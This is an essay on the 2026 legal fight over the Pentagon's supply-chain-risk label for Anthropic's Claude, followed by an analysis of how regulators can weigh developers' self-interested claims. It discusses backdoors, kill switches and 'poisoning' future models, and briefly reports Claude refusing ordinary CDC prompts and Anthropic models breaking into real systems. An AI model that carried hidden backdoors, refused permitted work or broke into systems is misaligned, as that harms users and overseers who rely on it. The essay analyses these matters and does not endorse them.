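American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could select and attack a target by itself. The department still granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company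 an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In the autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It defended the restriction on autonomous weapons with a disclaimer, saying that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could kill people. In an email on 15 January 2026, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from its understanding of how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". He was therefore also giving an assurance that Anthropic understood Claude well enough to know where it would fail.

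This disclaimer put Anthropic's revenue at risk. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In a declaration, the company estimated that it would probably lose multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures took full effect.

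Anthropic had a reason to make that estimate large, since it needed to show the court serious harm, but the government did not rebut it. Amodei had also made the same argument in private emails to Michael, which began in December, before the dispute became public. Both facts count against the view that Anthropic invented its doubts for publicity. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had since risen. Lin attributed the rise to the preliminary injunction, an early order that had suspended the measures she was reviewing. Anthropic may have expected some customers to admire the refusal, but it could hardly have planned on the injunction.

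Michael set out the government's case in a memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model might contain backdoors giving its maker hidden access.

Anthropic responded with another disclaimer, telling the courts that once the military had deployed Claude, the company could not access, alter or shut down the model, or see the department's prompts. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software. It must instead train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The usage policy was only a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it on the department's systems.

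Anthropic gained by denying that it had control because the Pentagon, unlike most regulators, was worried that the developer could switch off its own model. The denial applied only to the military's copies. Three months later, when the export controls arrived, Anthropic cut off its commercial customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic did not deny that it shapes Claude before delivery. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the courts that it trains Claude to follow principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Amodei said this training gives Claude an identity, a character and values. Anthropic normally presents such training as a reason to trust the model.

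The two positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of control. The denial was about altering or shutting down a model after release, while the descriptions of training were about shaping its behaviour beforehand.

### The California ruling

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the dispute over each designation went to a different court. Lin's case concerned the narrower statute, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.

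By the time Lin ruled on 27 August, the government had largely abandoned the backdoor theory. In a 17 March declaration, Michael had said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off the department's use of Claude before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. In later briefs, the government told Lin that real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern". It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

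Lin therefore treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed. That is a legal status and does not mean that she had an expert inspect the systems. There are still good reasons to believe the claim. It was specific, and Anthropic made it in a court declaration. The government ran Claude on systems it controlled, employed people able to look for a backdoor, and would have helped its case greatly by finding one. But the government did not explain technically how a backdoor might work, and it then moved to a different argument.

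That argument was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude. Lin gave two main answers. First, many defence suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update, so the danger was not particular to Anthropic. Second, nothing suggested that Anthropic wanted to do so. It had stated its restrictions openly, while the statute targeted covert acts. Anthropic argued more bluntly in the parallel case that a real saboteur would have quietly signed the department's terms.

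Lin also observed that the government had not explained why its own testing would miss a tampered model. The department could reasonably have doubted its tests, since tests are poor at catching hidden faults, but that doubt would apply equally to every other developer's models. Lin found that the department's only objection specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust.

She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition. She also found signs that the stated reasons were a pretext. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Officials also have a stake in what they say about control, and here the government was the party that changed its account of who controlled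 the model.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Challenges under the broader statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, two of the three judges upheld Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain.

At the hearing in May, the judges in the majority had already shown more interest in opacity than in backdoors. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the worry about a kill switch, because the department would still have an unpredictable model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box". Opacity sometimes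 gives a developer a convenient excuse, but these judges treated it as a reason to let a customer exclude a developer, even though, as Axios noted, every developer's models are opaque.

Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on Anthropic's own account of its training. "As Anthropic admits," he wrote, the company "encodes restrictions into Claude" to stop it from doing tasks Anthropic doesn't want done. He added that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes such an episode in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

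The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about it, and the majority found that this had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin had given the same episode little weight. Neither side disputed in her court that Amodei had told the department, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company had no objection.

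The admission about training was so damaging because of the statute's wording. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. (CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.) Under those definitions, a company that openly trains a model to refuse certain tasks can be a supply chain risk, however good its reasons.

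Anthropic's statement that it had no backdoor or kill switch did not help it much, because the statement was about the copy already installed and the majority was concerned with the next version. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account on a small legal and technology blog.

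| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Anthropic's lack of access after deployment | Undisputed, and damaging to the government's case | Not decisive, because the department will need new versions |
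| Anthropic's influence over new versions | Common to many suppliers, with no sign that Anthropic would abuse it | Supports exclusion, whatever Anthropic's motives |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

The difference in statutes explains much of the disagreement. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in her statute. But the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

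### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reasoning that "manipulate" takes its meaning from nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so refers to subversive acts carried out by deception. On her reading, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

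Her reading would also do less to discourage candour. Under the majority's approach, a developer that explains how it trains its models to refuse dangerous requests is supplying evidence that a customer can use to exclude it. A developer with similar restrictions that describes them vaguely gives a hostile official less to cite. Regulators who want detailed disclosures about training have some reason to regret that, even if they think the Pentagon should be free to choose its suppliers. (Anthropic agrees that the Pentagon should be. It argued that the department could simply have ended its contracts in the ordinary way.)

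On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 act remains in force until a court decides otherwise.

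### One claim, several audiences

Anthropic's motives for claiming or disclaiming control over Claude vary, because either can help or hurt it. Telling the courts that it could not interfere with the military's copies of Claude helped its position, but it lost by telling the department that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Its descriptions of training usually help it with customers who want a safe model, but they hurt it before the D.C. Circuit.

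A claim that a developer cannot switch off its model can help or hurt the developer, depending on who hears it. Andreessen Horowitz in effect made this claim in 2024 to argue against California's shutdown provision, and Anthropic made it in 2026 to defend itself against a charge of sabotage. A safety regulator might treat the same claim as a reason to delay a release, since nobody could recall the model if it misbehaved. An official who asks only whether the claim benefits the company will therefore get different answers in different settings.

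The benefit can also change over time. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two restrictions for more than a year before treating them as grounds for exclusion. When Anthropic first described how it trains Claude, it had little reason to expect that judges would cite such descriptions against it, so the fact that they later did doesn't make those descriptions reluctant admissions. To judge how much a motive may have influenced a claim, officials need to know what the speaker stood to gain from the audience at the time.

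## When does a statement from an interested party carry information?

To judge whether a developer's statement carries information, a regulator has to ask how likely the developer would have been to make it if it were false. If the developer would have been just as likely to make it, the statement carries no information. A regulator can't conclude that a statement is false just because the developer profits from it, since companies often profit from saying true things.

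### Working out the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability that the developer would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that it would make the statement if it were false. A regulator can write its current belief as odds and then multiply:

odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's tests would catch a hidden fault, and the developer says they would. The official estimates that developers make this claim 95% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, since customers like to hear it and nobody can easily check. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.19. This raises the odds from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 0.51, and the probability from 30% to about 34%.

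Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 developers in this position, 300 have good tests, and 285 of those say so. The other 700 don't, but 560 of them say they do. The official hears 845 assurances, of which 285 are true.

Suppose a penalty for false statements cuts the share of developers without good tests who give the assurance anyway from 80% to 20%. Only 140 developers now make the false claim, so 285 of 425 assurances are true, and the official's belief that a given assurance is true should rise to about 67%, even though its wording hasn't changed. The penalty also makes silence more informative, because the share of silent developers who have good tests falls from about 10% to less than 3%.

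Disclaimers work the same way. Suppose the official is already 70% sure that a developer cannot explain its model's decisions, and that a developer in that position would admit it 60% of the time. A developer that can explain the decisions might falsely say it cannot 30% of the time, perhaps to avoid a duty to give reasons to people the model turned down. The disclaimer should then raise the official's belief to about 82%. If a developer that can explain the decisions would make the same disclaimer only 5% of the time, because it would lose sales, the official's belief should rise to about 97%.

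| Statement | Belief before | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance with no penalty for lying | 30% | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 34% |
| Assurance with a penalty | 30% | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 67% |
| Disclaimer that often suits the speaker | 70% | 60% | 30% | 2 | 82% |
| Disclaimer that usually hurts the speaker | 70% | 60% | 5% | 12 | 97% |

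These percentages are invented, and a real official would have to guess at them, but the exercise shows officials what to look for. A developer's motives, its record of earlier claims and the chance that someone will check all affect how often it would say something false. So does the wording of the claim, because a developer without good tests can safely call its testing "robust" but takes more of a risk if it says that its auditors found 12 of 15 planted faults.

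### What survives when talk is cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make, nobody can check it, and the speaker suffers no penalty if it is false. A regulator can still get rough information from cheap talk by an interested party, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

In their model, a sender knows a fact and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In the simplest version, the fact is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Let θ be how much freedom a new AI model can safely have, from 0 (no release) to 1 (release without limits). The regulator wants to grant exactly θ. The developer knows θ but wants θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the freedom granted and the freedom it wanted.

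The regulator cannot rely on exact reports of θ. If it believed them, a developer with θ = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1 would report 0.6, and if it learned to subtract 0.1, the developer would report 0.7. Any code precise enough for the regulator to recover θ would also let the developer choose its own level of freedom, and the developer would choose θ + *b*.

Vague reports can work, because they make a small exaggeration impossible. Suppose the developer can say only "strict limits" or "light limits", and says "strict" whenever θ is below some cut-off *x*. On hearing "strict", the regulator knows only that θ lies between 0 and *x*, so it grants the midpoint, *x*/2. On hearing "light", it grants (1 + *x*)/2. For the arrangement to hold, a developer exactly at the cut-off must not care which message it sends. The freedom it wants, *x* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two amounts on offer:

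*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = ½ − 2*b*

The cut-off has to be above zero, so two messages are possible only if the developer's bias, *b*, is less than ¼. If the bias is ¼ or more, the developer would ask for light limits whatever it knew, so the regulator would learn nothing.

If *b* = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the regulator grants 0.15 when the developer says "strict" and 0.65 when it says "light". A developer whose model can safely have 0.2 would like 0.3. Saying "light" would get it far more freedom than even it thinks wise, so it truthfully says "strict". With these two messages, the regulator's average squared error is 0.031, compared with about 0.083 with no message. A third message would be possible only if *b* were below 1/12. More generally, Sobel and Crawford proved that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences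 get closer.

In this example, the unwelcome message, "strict limits", is also the more precise one, because it places θ in the bottom 30% of the range, while "light limits" places it anywhere in the other 70%. A regulator dealing with a mildly biased developer should therefore pay more attention to a broad warning than to a broad reassurance, and shouldn't read much into fine gradations of either.

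The result depends on the developer having something to lose from too much freedom, such as a disaster with its own model. If the developer wanted the lightest possible rules whatever the facts, its cheap talk would carry no information. The result also requires that the developer know θ and the regulator know *b*, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI. A regulator can also make talk useless by ignoring all of it, since the developer then has no reason to choose its words carefully.

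### When silence is bad news

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory of direct communication into work on cheap talk and work on verifiable facts, which a speaker can withhold but not misstate. Developers' statements often fall between the two, because a company can lie about a test result but risks exposure. Where the risk is high enough to rule out lying, a regulator can learn a good deal from what a developer leaves out.

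Suppose five developers have each tried to find planted faults in their models. Their success rates are 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, and the regulator knows these figures but not which belongs to whom. Each developer may publish its rate or keep quiet. If all five kept quiet, the regulator would assume the average, 50%, for each. The developers with 90% and 70% would therefore do better by publishing. The remaining three average 30%, so the developer with 50% would publish as well. The last two average 20%, so the developer with 30% would also publish. The regulator could then infer that the one silent developer's rate is 10%.

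A salesman who could publish all his data about a product gains nothing by concealing some of it from a buyer who understands his habits. Economists call this result unravelling. Milgrom (1981) proved it in *Good News and Bad News*, gave a regulated firm facing its regulator as another case of the same kind, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. Because the salesman could always publish everything, he will conceal something only if the buyer then thinks at least as well of the product as the full data would justify. The buyer's opinion is therefore never too low. But a buyer who understands the salesman's habits is also right on average, so the opinion can never be too high either.

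The buyer in this model assumes that the seller withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". This is justified only under demanding conditions. Disclosure itself must not burden the seller, whereas a developer that publishes the details of an attack on its model may help attackers. The buyer must also be able to tell when the seller is withholding something. In effect, Milgrom's buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

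A regulator usually can't verify that, because a silent developer may simply not have run the test. Suppose that half of all developers have run it, that their results are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and that the regulator can't tell which developers have run it. The unravelling then stops partway. Developers with results above about 41% publish. Those with worse results stay silent, and the regulator can't distinguish them from developers that never tested, so its best guess about any silent developer is also about 41%. A developer that expects a bad result can do better still by not testing at all, since it can then truthfully say that it doesn't know. A regulator can prevent this by requiring every developer to run the test, even if publication stays voluntary.

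Unravelling can also stop when the seller has more data than the buyer can absorb. Milgrom found an equilibrium for this case in which the seller reports the most favourable items and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item reported. If a developer chose three of its ten safety scores for a summary, and they were 98%, 96% and 95%, a sceptical reader would conclude that the other seven were 95% or lower, but would not know whether they were 94% or 20%.

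Even when the conditions hold, people may not be sceptical enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple game in which one player held private information and could disclose it to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers assumed the withheld information was better than it was. Senders' predictions of receivers' behaviour were accurate on average, and senders who expected to gain more from silence withheld more.

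Regulators have more time and expertise than the players in a laboratory game, but they seldom get the quick, repeated feedback that helped those players. They may not find out what a developer left out for years, if ever. An agency could make up for this with a fixed rule, such as treating any result missing from a required list as a failure until the developer supplies it.

### Statements against interest

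Courts have long faced the same problem with speakers who aren't there to answer questions. They generally exclude hearsay, a statement made out of court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, American federal courts make an exception if the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to their money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. According to a report from the New Jersey Courts, the committee behind the rule assumed that people don't say damaging things about themselves unless they have good reason to think them true.

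A statement from an interested party is persuasive when it has a high likelihood ratio, meaning that the party would be much more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. An example is a disclaimer that a developer would usually make if it were true, but only 5% of the time if it were false.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered how far this trust should extend in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris. Harris admitted carrying the drugs but said they belonged to Williamson. He also described a Cuban supplier, a note and a planned delivery to a dumpster, then admitted he had made these details up. When Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, the prosecution had a drug enforcement agent repeat his statements.

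The Court held that judges must examine each remark separately, because Harris's damaging admissions did not make the rest of his confession more credible. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote, and a truth that damages the speaker is especially persuasive. She thought some of Harris's remarks would qualify, such as his statement that he knew what was in the suitcases, because by making it he gave up his only possible defence. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three colleagues would have excluded the whole confession. They reasoned that Harris had been caught red-handed, so he lost little by admitting guilt, and he could hope for a lighter sentence by presenting someone else as the bigger criminal.

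Regulators can read developers' disclosures in the same way. Anthropic's admission in July 2026 that its models had broken into real systems was plainly against its interest, and it has held up. The company later withdrew its first explanation of the causes, which had suited it better. Ginsburg's point also applies here, so an admission deserves less weight if the developer makes it after a journalist or a victim has found the evidence.

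The argument also works better against lies than against mistakes. The Supreme Court listed several dangers of hearsay, including that the speaker may have misperceived events or that listeners may have misunderstood the words. A developer that admits a damaging fault probably believes the fault exists, but may still be wrong about its cause.

A statement that seems to go against the speaker's interest is weaker evidence when an official cannot tell which way that interest runs. Both warnings and disclaimers can be ambiguous in this way. Amazon, for example, had mixed interests when it reportedly warned the government about a jailbreak of an Anthropic model. As a major investor in Anthropic, it seemed to be speaking against its own interest, but it also develops its own models and could gain from a competitor's trouble.

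An official who is unsure how likely a false statement is can average the possibilities. In the earlier example, suppose it is equally likely that a developer able to explain its model would deny being able to 30% of the time or 5% of the time. The average is 17.5%, the likelihood ratio is about 3.4, and the disclaimer raises the official's belief that it is true from 70% to about 89%. The official should average the chances of a false statement before calculating, because averaging the two final beliefs gives a slightly wrong answer. If the official learned that the developer was facing a lawsuit over unexplained decisions, the official would give the 30% figure more weight.

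### Signals that cost more to fake

A developer can also make its claims more credible by backing them with an action that would be harder to take if the claims were false. The best-known example comes from the economist Michael Spence, who in 1973 treated higher education as a way for talented workers to show employers their talent, as Milgrom recounts. Even if a degree taught nothing useful, employers could infer talent from it as long as less talented workers found it harder to get.

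A developer's statement carries information when making it would cost a careless developer more than a careful one. Suppose a developer would gain $5 million if a regulator believed that its model had no serious hidden faults, and it offers to pay $20 million if outsiders find one within a year. A careful developer, with a 5% chance of paying, expects to lose $1 million and comes out ahead. A careless one, with a 60% chance, expects to lose $12 million and would do better not to make the offer. The offer is therefore evidence that the developer is careful. A $4 million gift to safety research would not be, because either developer would give $4 million to gain $5 million.

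The promise carries information only if the developer can pay and outsiders look hard enough to find the fault. A start-up with $1 million in the bank risks little by promising $20 million. If outsiders had only a 10% chance of finding an existing fault, the careless developer's expected loss would fall to $1.2 million, and it would make the promise too.

Several different beliefs may also lead a company to the same costly act. Anthropic's costly refusal of the Pentagon's terms is strong evidence that the company cared about its two restrictions, but weaker evidence that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, because a company with a purely moral objection to such weapons might also have refused.

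### Biased advisers

The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a rational decision-maker can have good reason to prefer advice from a biased source over neutral advice, even when the biased advice is no easier to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy. When an adviser known to favour a policy recommends against it, the leader learns of dangers that a neutral adviser could not have conveyed as well.

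Suppose a regulator is 95% sure that a model is safe and will block it only if that figure falls below 80%. A neutral adviser objects to 80% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones, so an objection is four times as likely when the model is unsafe. After hearing one, the regulator is still about 83% sure that the model is safe and releases it, so the neutral adviser can never change the decision. An adviser who favours release objects to only 40% of unsafe models but just 5% of safe ones. An objection from this adviser is eight times as likely when the model is unsafe, which lowers the regulator's confidence to about 70% and leads it to block the model.

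The enthusiast still approves 60% of unsafe models, so a regulator would be unwise to rely on that approval. The regulator must also know which way the adviser leans. Martin Casado's retraction of the black-box claim, for example, was more persuasive to anyone who knew that his firm opposed strict regulation of AI. An adviser who understands this could exploit it by maintaining a reputation for one view and making a surprising statement only when it would benefit them.

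A regulator often has to choose between its own staff, who share its aims but know less, and a developer's engineers, who know more but have different aims. Park and Squintani (2024) modelled a similar choice for a political leader and found that neither kind of adviser is always better. They also found that if the leader consults both, an increase in the biased expert's bias can lead the leader to dismiss the adviser who shares the leader's aims. This can happen when a second source reduces the influence of each report, which lets the biased expert exaggerate slightly without the risk of moving the leader further than the expert wants.

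### Advisers with opposed interests

In *A model of expertise* (2001), a decision-maker hears from two informed but biased experts in turn. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposing biases, a single round of advice does not reveal the whole truth, but a longer debate that allows rebuttal can.

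The likelihood ratio shows why it matters whether a statement serves the speaker's interest or goes against it. The official in the earlier example was 30% sure that a developer's tests would catch a hidden fault, and 34% sure after the developer said they would. If a second developer examined the same tests and gave the same assurance, again with a 95% chance of saying so if it were true and 80% if it were false, the official's belief would rise only to about 38%. If the second opinion came instead from a critic of the developer, who would concede the point 50% of the time if it were true and 5% if it were false, the concession would raise the official's belief to about 84%.

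Both calculations assume that each speaker judged the tests separately. If the second developer only repeated the first one's claim, the official should stay at 34%. The model's result that a second like-minded expert never helps also depends on both experts knowing the same facts. A second developer that had run its own tests might well add information.

Opponents are useful only if they disagree about the question at hand. Two developers may compete for customers and still both want regulators to accept their own test reports, so neither has much reason to expose the weakness of such reports in general. A developer and a campaigner for stricter rules disagree about regulation, but both may gain if officials believe that a new model is extraordinarily powerful, because that belief helps the developer impress investors and strengthens the campaigner's case for action. An official who heard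 the same claim from both could easily mistake it for a concession by one side.

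## How can someone who is not an expert decide which expert to believe?

Suppose a developer's chief scientist tells a regulator that a new model working on customers' computers will stay within the limits those customers set. An outside researcher says it won't. Both cite experiments, and the regulator can't follow either set well enough to find the mistake. Knowing what each stands to gain helps, but it isn't enough to determine who is right.

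In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that a layperson can reasonably believe an expert without understanding the expert's reasons. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never examined the evidence, and many could not assess it if they did. But they have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for believing it. Hardwig, who had struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, admitted that he might never be able to check the case for relativity himself. He concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, because people who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder beliefs.

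He added that people may rely on one another in a long chain only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. A patient trusts a doctor, who trusts a cardiologist, who trusts the researchers who ran a trial. When a chief executive tells an official that "we understand how the model works", the official is trusting the executive, who is trusting the company's engineers. But the engineers may have no explanation of how the model works either, in which case nobody in the chain has the evidence. An official with no technical training can still ask who did the work behind a claim, what they did and when.

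Hardwig left open what to do when experts disagree. The legal scholar Scott Brewer addressed this in 1998, and *Expertise on Trial* (2018) sets out his argument. A judge who evaluates the science directly is only guessing. A judge can look for contradictions and other lapses of ordinary logic, but few expert errors are that obvious. A confident manner has no particular connection with being right. Credentials are more promising, but a layperson needs another expert to say which credentials count, and opposing experts often have equally good ones. Brewer concluded that when the experts are sincere and about equally well credentialed, a non-expert will on average do no better than a coin toss. He considered a verdict reached this way illegitimate even if it happened to be correct.

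Some philosophers are just as pessimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the search for a general solution. But Brewer's coin toss assumes that both experts are sincere and evenly matched. A regulator often has reason to doubt one of these assumptions, and can then do better than chance. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, agreement among other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

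### Judging an argument by its form

Goldman divided what experts say into esoteric statements, which a layperson cannot check, and exoteric ones, which a layperson can. "The features associated with deception stayed inactive" is esoteric, while "We ran the test 300 times, and nobody outside the company has seen the transcripts" is exoteric. Much of what weakens a developer's claim is exoteric. When Apollo Research said it had only three days to examine OpenAI's model Astra, any official could understand why that limited its conclusions.

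A layperson can also watch how the two sides respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, Goldman thought this a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign that the first knows more. In an example from Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), someone who denies evolution says there are no fossils that link one species to another. A palaeontologist lists a series of them leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are no such fossils. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier hasn't replied. Anderson called this dialogic irrationality and counted it as a sign that a speaker's claims aren't based on responsible use of the evidence.

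Martin Casado failed Anderson's test when he kept the black-box claim pinned to his Twitter timeline after retracting it, while Anthropic passed by correcting its first account of the July 2026 incidents.

However, passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. Anderson's denier could have passed by falsely answering that two of the fossil animals were reptiles. Goldman also warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are, and large developers employ people to answer criticism. An official should therefore show the critic the developer's reply and ask what is still wrong with it, preferably in writing, where quickness and polish matter less.

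### When experts share an employer

A developer can often produce many experts who agree with it. Goldman showed with the likelihood ratio why their number may mean nothing. If two engineers, A and B, both vouch for a claim, the strength of their combined evidence is:

[P(A vouches | true) ÷ P(A vouches | false)] × [P(B vouches | A vouches, true) ÷ P(B vouches | A vouches, false)]

Suppose expert A would vouch for the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 45% if it were false, a ratio of 90 ÷ 45, or 2. Expert B works for the same company and backs A's public statements 80% of the time, whether they are true or not. B's ratio is 80 ÷ 80, or 1, so B's support adds no evidence. An official who initially thought the claim 50% likely to be true should move to 67% after hearing A and stay there after hearing B. If B instead worked elsewhere, ran a separate test and would agree 80% of the time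 if the claim were true but only 20% if it were false, B's ratio would be 4. The combined ratio would then be 8, and the official should move to 89%.

Goldman's result is that B's agreement with A adds no evidence if B is as likely to agree when A is wrong as when A is right. This can happen even if B does not defer blindly to A, since two honest engineers who rely on the same flawed test will make the same mistake. B's agreement can still add evidence if B is only partly independent. For example, a colleague who went through A's reasoning and looked for faults that A had not considered would add something, provided the colleague might have refused to agree.

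In *When experts disagree*, Coady replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. This objection has some merit because people may choose carefully whom to follow, and when a sensible person does so, their decision to trust A is some evidence that A is reliable. Employees who repeat their company's position usually have not made that kind of choice.

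Anderson placed more weight on agreement, but only among a large and varied group of experts. Her example was climate change, where one survey of scientific papers had found that 75% endorsed or took for granted the theory that people are warming the climate, 25% took no position and none rejected it. She advised laypeople to suspend judgment where no such consensus exists. Researchers are far from a consensus on whether developers can find hidden faults in their models, but a regulator facing a release date still has to decide.

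Credentials pose a similar problem. Anderson ranked sources from laypeople up to the leaders of a field, and gave much more authority to scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in it. She also counted a conflict of interest as evidence against a speaker's honesty. A layperson can apply both criteria to climate science, where many leading researchers have no product to sell. In frontier AI, many of the highest-ranked experts work for developers, and they may know things about an unreleased model that no academic could find out. An official who excluded everyone with a conflict of interest would lose most of the people who know the model best.

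Officials can at least check that an expert's credentials are in the subject the claim is about. *Expertise on Trial* cites a case in which an American court refused to let an expert on paved-road bicycle races testify about the standard of care in mountain-bike races. Similarly, a celebrated programmer may know no more about interpretability than any well-read outsider, and an interpretability researcher may never have studied how to keep an agent inside a test environment.

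### Disclosing a conflict can make advice worse

Goldman thought that a layperson with nothing else to go on should prefer an expert who has no reason to mislead over one who does. Bias can affect honest experts too. In an experiment published in 2013 and cited by Saks (2023), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders, and led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so the difference did not come from lawyers picking sympathetic experts.

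Regulators commonly respond to such bias by requiring experts to disclose who pays them. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which disclosure made the advice more biased. People estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Advisers who were paid more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who were paid more when the estimate was too high suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret, and about $24 if they knew the estimator would be told about it.

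Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were worse than those of people who had not been told about it. In later experiments, the same researchers found two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. Advisers expect their listeners to discount what they say, and they feel freer to mislead someone they have warned.

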